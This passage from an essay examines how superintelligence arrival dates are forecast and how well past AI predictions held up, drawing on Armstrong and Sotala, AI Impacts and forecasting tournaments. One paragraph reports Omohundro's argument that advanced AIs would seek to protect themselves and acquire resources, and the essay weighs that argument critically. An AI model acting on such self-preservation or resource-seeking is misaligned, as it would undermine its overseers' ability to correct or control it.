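Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the concept of superintelligence, which they write has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They replace intelligence with two ideas, capability and power. A very capable system might have little power if people controlled what it could do. This distinction is useful for anyone worried about control, but it doesn't affect when superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a system that met his definition would still be a superintelligence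 if people kept it firmly under control.

Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. This is right, because a technology that will eventually exceed people at everything could also have slow effects at first. The disagreement may be partly about words. In an interview described in the post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions, and many people would call such systems human-level AI.

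### Predicting a discovery before anyone makes it

Some philosophers argue that nobody can date superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we can't know in advance what we will discover. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel. Asked what a wheel is, he describes a hub, spokes and a rim. He has then invented the wheel himself, so nobody needs to invent it later.

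The argument succeeds against detailed predictions of new ideas. If human-level AI needs a method that nobody has thought of, no one can now say how it will work. But a forecaster can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. MacIntyre's Stone Age man could have said that people would probably find an easier way to move heavy loads. Likewise, some people correctly dated a computer's victory over the world chess champion without having to design the program. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

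The argument mostly doesn't apply to forecasts that give only probabilities. Davidson estimates how often ambitious research succeeds, which requires no knowledge of the discovery. But his estimate is vague, because someone who doesn't know what is missing can't work out how much of the search remains and has to spread her probability over many decades.

Forecasts that rely on scaling known methods escape it in a different way, because they don't predict a new idea. If training a larger model with present methods were enough, the date would depend on chips, electricity and money, which engineers can plan for. However, nobody knows whether present methods are enough, and we may find out only by trying. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the view that they are enough, and an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2040 if so. If they aren't, she gives it 10%. Her total is:

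0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 38%

Popper's argument gives her a reason to treat the 40% and the 10% as tentative, but not to refuse to estimate them. It also counts against confident sceptics, because someone who thinks future discoveries are unpredictable can't also claim to know that the necessary ones are centuries away. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more consistent, since he limits his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years and is sceptical of longer forecasts.

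### Choices presented as destiny

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that long-range forecasts of AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They think a forecaster has to take a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. In their view, science can't settle any of these questions.

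Some writers call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide them by how certain they are. Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as inevitable. Vinge did so in 1983, although he said that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted". Kurzweil calls the Singularity our destiny, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described technological progress as unstoppable. Such language hides the fact that companies choose to build AI and governments choose to let them. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, say only that the transformation is likely.

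Fisher and Severini give an early example of extrapolation going wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal output to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar mistakes with different curves. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

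They also suspect that the surveys Bostrom used repeated older beliefs about the Singularity in a more respectable form, since about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Those beliefs may have influenced the results, but probably only modestly, since the most-cited AI authors gave a date only ten years later than the whole sample did. A belief may also be true even if its holders got it from a dubious source.

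A forecaster can answer most of the historical argument by giving probabilities and stating which choices they depend on. She might say that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 if companies keep investing at the present rate, and a 15% chance if governments agree to limit the largest training runs. If she thinks such an agreement has a 20% chance, her overall forecast is 43%. This forecast does not present the outcome as destiny, and a government can see from it how much its decision matters.

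Someone who expects AGI soon can also reject Fisher and Severini's claim that she must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. Steady progress is enough to reach any fixed level eventually, and it will do so soon if that level is close.

Their point about competition is harder to answer. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first, so the belief is partly self-fulfilling. A forecaster who includes this effect in her estimate may get an accurate one. But she can't use a high estimate as evidence that nobody could have stopped the race, because she reached it partly by assuming that nobody would try.

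## How past forecasts turned out

Critics of AI forecasts often point out that earlier ones failed. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. The best-known study of this record is Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, which also sorted predictions by type and method.

### Ninety-five dates

Two researchers working for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

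- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's answer.
- If someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

Dating some statements required judgement. For example, "within thirty years" can mean about thirty years from now or any time before then, and the second reading makes the predicted date 15 years earlier.

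The forecast dates varied so much that many must be wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 of the forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert, and the two groups' dates looked alike. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. One is that they always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work sound important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The data gave this some support, since 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The other joke, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of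 those placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012. The predicted wait for AI was about as long in these forecasts as in the others, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts contained the same errors. They found no sign that experts were better than other people at predicting when AI would arrive.

### A mistake in the spreadsheet

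The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, meaning an expert's unexplained judgement. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

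Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the wider conclusion still holds. Experts still contradict one another, many of their predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely become skilled at this kind of task. These are good reasons to distrust any single expert's date, but weaker reasons to distrust the whole group. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that a set of forecasts can be informative even when most of them are far off.

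Armstrong then divided the forecasters into four groups. The percentages below come from his new count. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the data.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
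| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People who work on general intelligence gave dates close to the futurists' and 18 years earlier than other AI researchers', although each group's median comes from only 6 to 16 forecasts.

AI Impacts also removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person, which helped reduce the 95 forecasts to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. When AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person said AI would more likely than not exist, the median was 2037. The corrected data still didn't support the Maes-Garreau law, since a forecaster's age had almost no correlation with how long she expected to wait.

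The comparison with failed forecasts has a separate problem, which AI Impacts explains in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Shorter forecasts fail sooner, so failed forecasts look shorter than the rest even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failed forecasts but only a third of all forecasts. If failed forecasts look the same as the rest, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

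AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI about the same number of years away. This suggests that the later forecasters paid little attention to what had happened in between. But people can reasonably give the same number of years at different times. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will say it has an even chance of arriving within about 23 years, whether we ask her in 1990 or in 2010.

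### What published dates leave out

In 2012, 80 of the 95 dates still lay in the future, so nobody could say whether those forecasts were right. The other 15 had failed, and their dates could only have been too early. A forecast of AI by 1990 fails when 1990 passes without it, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2090 is too late until AI exists. Until then, every failed date will be too early, even if forecasters as a group tend to choose dates that are too late.

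The forecasts also came from publications, and people with exciting views are more likely to publish. AI Impacts found that published statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that in Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, 17 respondents expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50. The most popular answer has held up well. By contrast, all six published forecasts from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data gave dates within 30 years.

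In a study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) found that 46 of the 65 past AI forecasts in a collection came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI researchers, 18 were by a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992, so the collection can't show that experts kept promising human-level AI.

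It is also doubtful that some of the famous failed forecasts were ever made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one clear error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Good did make a forecast that failed. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected the necessary machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

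Muehlhauser concluded that people had high hopes for human-level AI mostly between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that do one specialized job. The argument that AI has repeatedly disappointed people is therefore based on something closer to one failed wave of forecasts than to several.

### Five famous predictions

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues examined five well-known predictions in more detail. They asked what had come true and whether people could have known this at the time.

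The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 predicted rapid progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines, and was badly wrong. Yet its organizers were the best experts available, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, probably looked easy. The organizers had at least one reason to doubt their forecast, because the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected such a computer to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought.

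Hubert Dreyfus did much better in his 1965 report for RAND. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, which people handle largely without conscious thought. Armstrong and colleagues judged that he was right about much of this, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser agreed after reading the report.

Dreyfus took his case too far. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess, and language models handle a great deal of ambiguity. Muehlhauser reads many of Dreyfus's claims about "digital computers" as claims about the programming methods of the 1960s, and fewer of them fail on that reading. On either reading, Dreyfus, who had no background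 in AI, was more accurate than the field's founders, so a forecaster's credentials can be a poor guide to accuracy.

Armstrong and colleagues derived three predictions from the intuitions behind John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, although the argument itself sets no limit on what machines can do. The first was that the programs of the time, which manipulated symbols with labels such as "block", would not lead to AI, and researchers did later move away from that approach. The second was that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning would help people design AI. Armstrong and colleagues counted this as correct too, although researchers could have changed their methods without philosophers' help. The third was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied the mind's functions. It was too early to judge this in 2014, but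 today's leading AI systems are software running on ordinary chips.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

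Armstrong and colleagues thought a 42% success rate for Kurzweil's predictions was impressive because many of them were specific. Whether it was impressive depends on how likely each prediction looked in 1999, which nobody recorded. In his own assessments, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extrapolating computing trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement, since he seemed to make poor use of feedback.

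The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI, even one built only to play chess, would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues considered it nearly certain that an AI could behave this way. They thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show that most AIs would, because many people could seek more power or better reasoning and choose not to. Omohundro gave no date, so even if he was right, his argument does not help forecast when superintelligence will arrive.

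Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous cases and found that all five predictors were overconfident and that models did better than intuition. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but research on expert judgement in other fields has also found that models do better.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often stated long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge. Recent forecasters have made scoring easier by giving probabilities for precise events a few years away, and their errors have gone in both directions.

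Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones that researchers had dated in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a review of 64 questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that Metaculus had expected faster progress than occurred.

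Later forecasts instead underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Sarma and colleagues discuss forecasting contests, organized by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark results. In 2021, the forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

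The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute has since surveyed a newer panel on AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

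*AI 2027* missed in the opposite direction. When its authors graded the scenario, they judged that events were moving more slowly than they had described. If progress ran at two-thirds of the scenario's speed, the nearly three years from its publication to the end of 2027 would become about four, and what it describes for late 2027 would happen in 2029. That would still be much closer to the scenario's date than to the dates in the 2040s that AI researchers gave in recent AI Impacts surveys.

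In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus objected that *AI 2027* presented a single story and gave no probabilities for others. Its supporting forecasts did include ranges of dates, but his objection is still a reason not to grade the story by whether all of it comes true. A long story made up of likely events will probably go wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to test whether progress matches the speed the story predicted.

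### What a poor record justifies

A forecaster who learns that similar forecasters have done badly should be less confident in her own forecast. Suppose her forecast for superintelligence is a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives about a 2% chance of arrival before 2040 and another 2% after 2080. If past forecasters' errors were typically twice as large as they expected, she should double the standard deviation. Once she removes the dates that have already passed, the chance of arrival before 2040 rises to about 12% and the chance after 2080 to about 17%, while her median moves by only about a year.

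Experts' poor record of forecasting AI makes a surprisingly early arrival of superintelligence more likely, as well as a late one. Someone who cites that record to dismiss superintelligence by 2040 is using it to support a confident forecast of their own.

The record of past forecasts would favour later dates if it showed that forecasters tend to predict superintelligence too early and that the cause persists. Failed forecasts can't show this by themselves, because superintelligence hasn't arrived and so only forecasts that were too early can have failed. Selection bias is a better reason to expect early dates. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that optimists are more likely to enter the field, and it estimates elsewhere that choosing an especially optimistic group makes the median date around two decades earlier. A forecaster should therefore move her date later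 if she took it from the public statements of people working on general intelligence, but not if she calculated it from measured trends, because researchers' optimism doesn't affect the measurements.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Forecasters have recently underestimated progress on benchmarks, but whether this supports earlier dates for superintelligence depends on why they did. If they misjudged how fast spending and computing power would grow, they have probably made the same mistake about superintelligence. If they overlooked how hard companies would work to raise scores on particular tests, the error is much weaker evidence about when AI will exceed people in virtually all domains.

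The scored questions are also easier than the long-range one. A benchmark has a fixed scale and recent results to extrapolate from, and forecasters soon find out how they did. Of the 172 questions in the institute's tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 38 as resolved, all short-term. The institute wanted to know whether accuracy on these was related to people's long-term forecasts. Nobody can check the long-term forecasts yet, so even a strong relationship would show only what accurate short-term forecasters believe about the distant future.

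The 2016 survey shows that researchers can be good at forecasting narrow milestones without being good at forecasting broad ones. They did well on milestones such as essays and video games, but the survey put machines that could do every task 75 years before machines that could do every occupation. At least one of those dates must be badly wrong.

Chess is the clearest case of a milestone that turned out to mean less than people expected. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field that says some early researchers believed a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. Later forecasters who extrapolated the trend got the date almost exactly right. But when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it could do nothing except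 play chess, so nobody could have inferred when human-level AI would arrive from even a perfect forecast of its victory.
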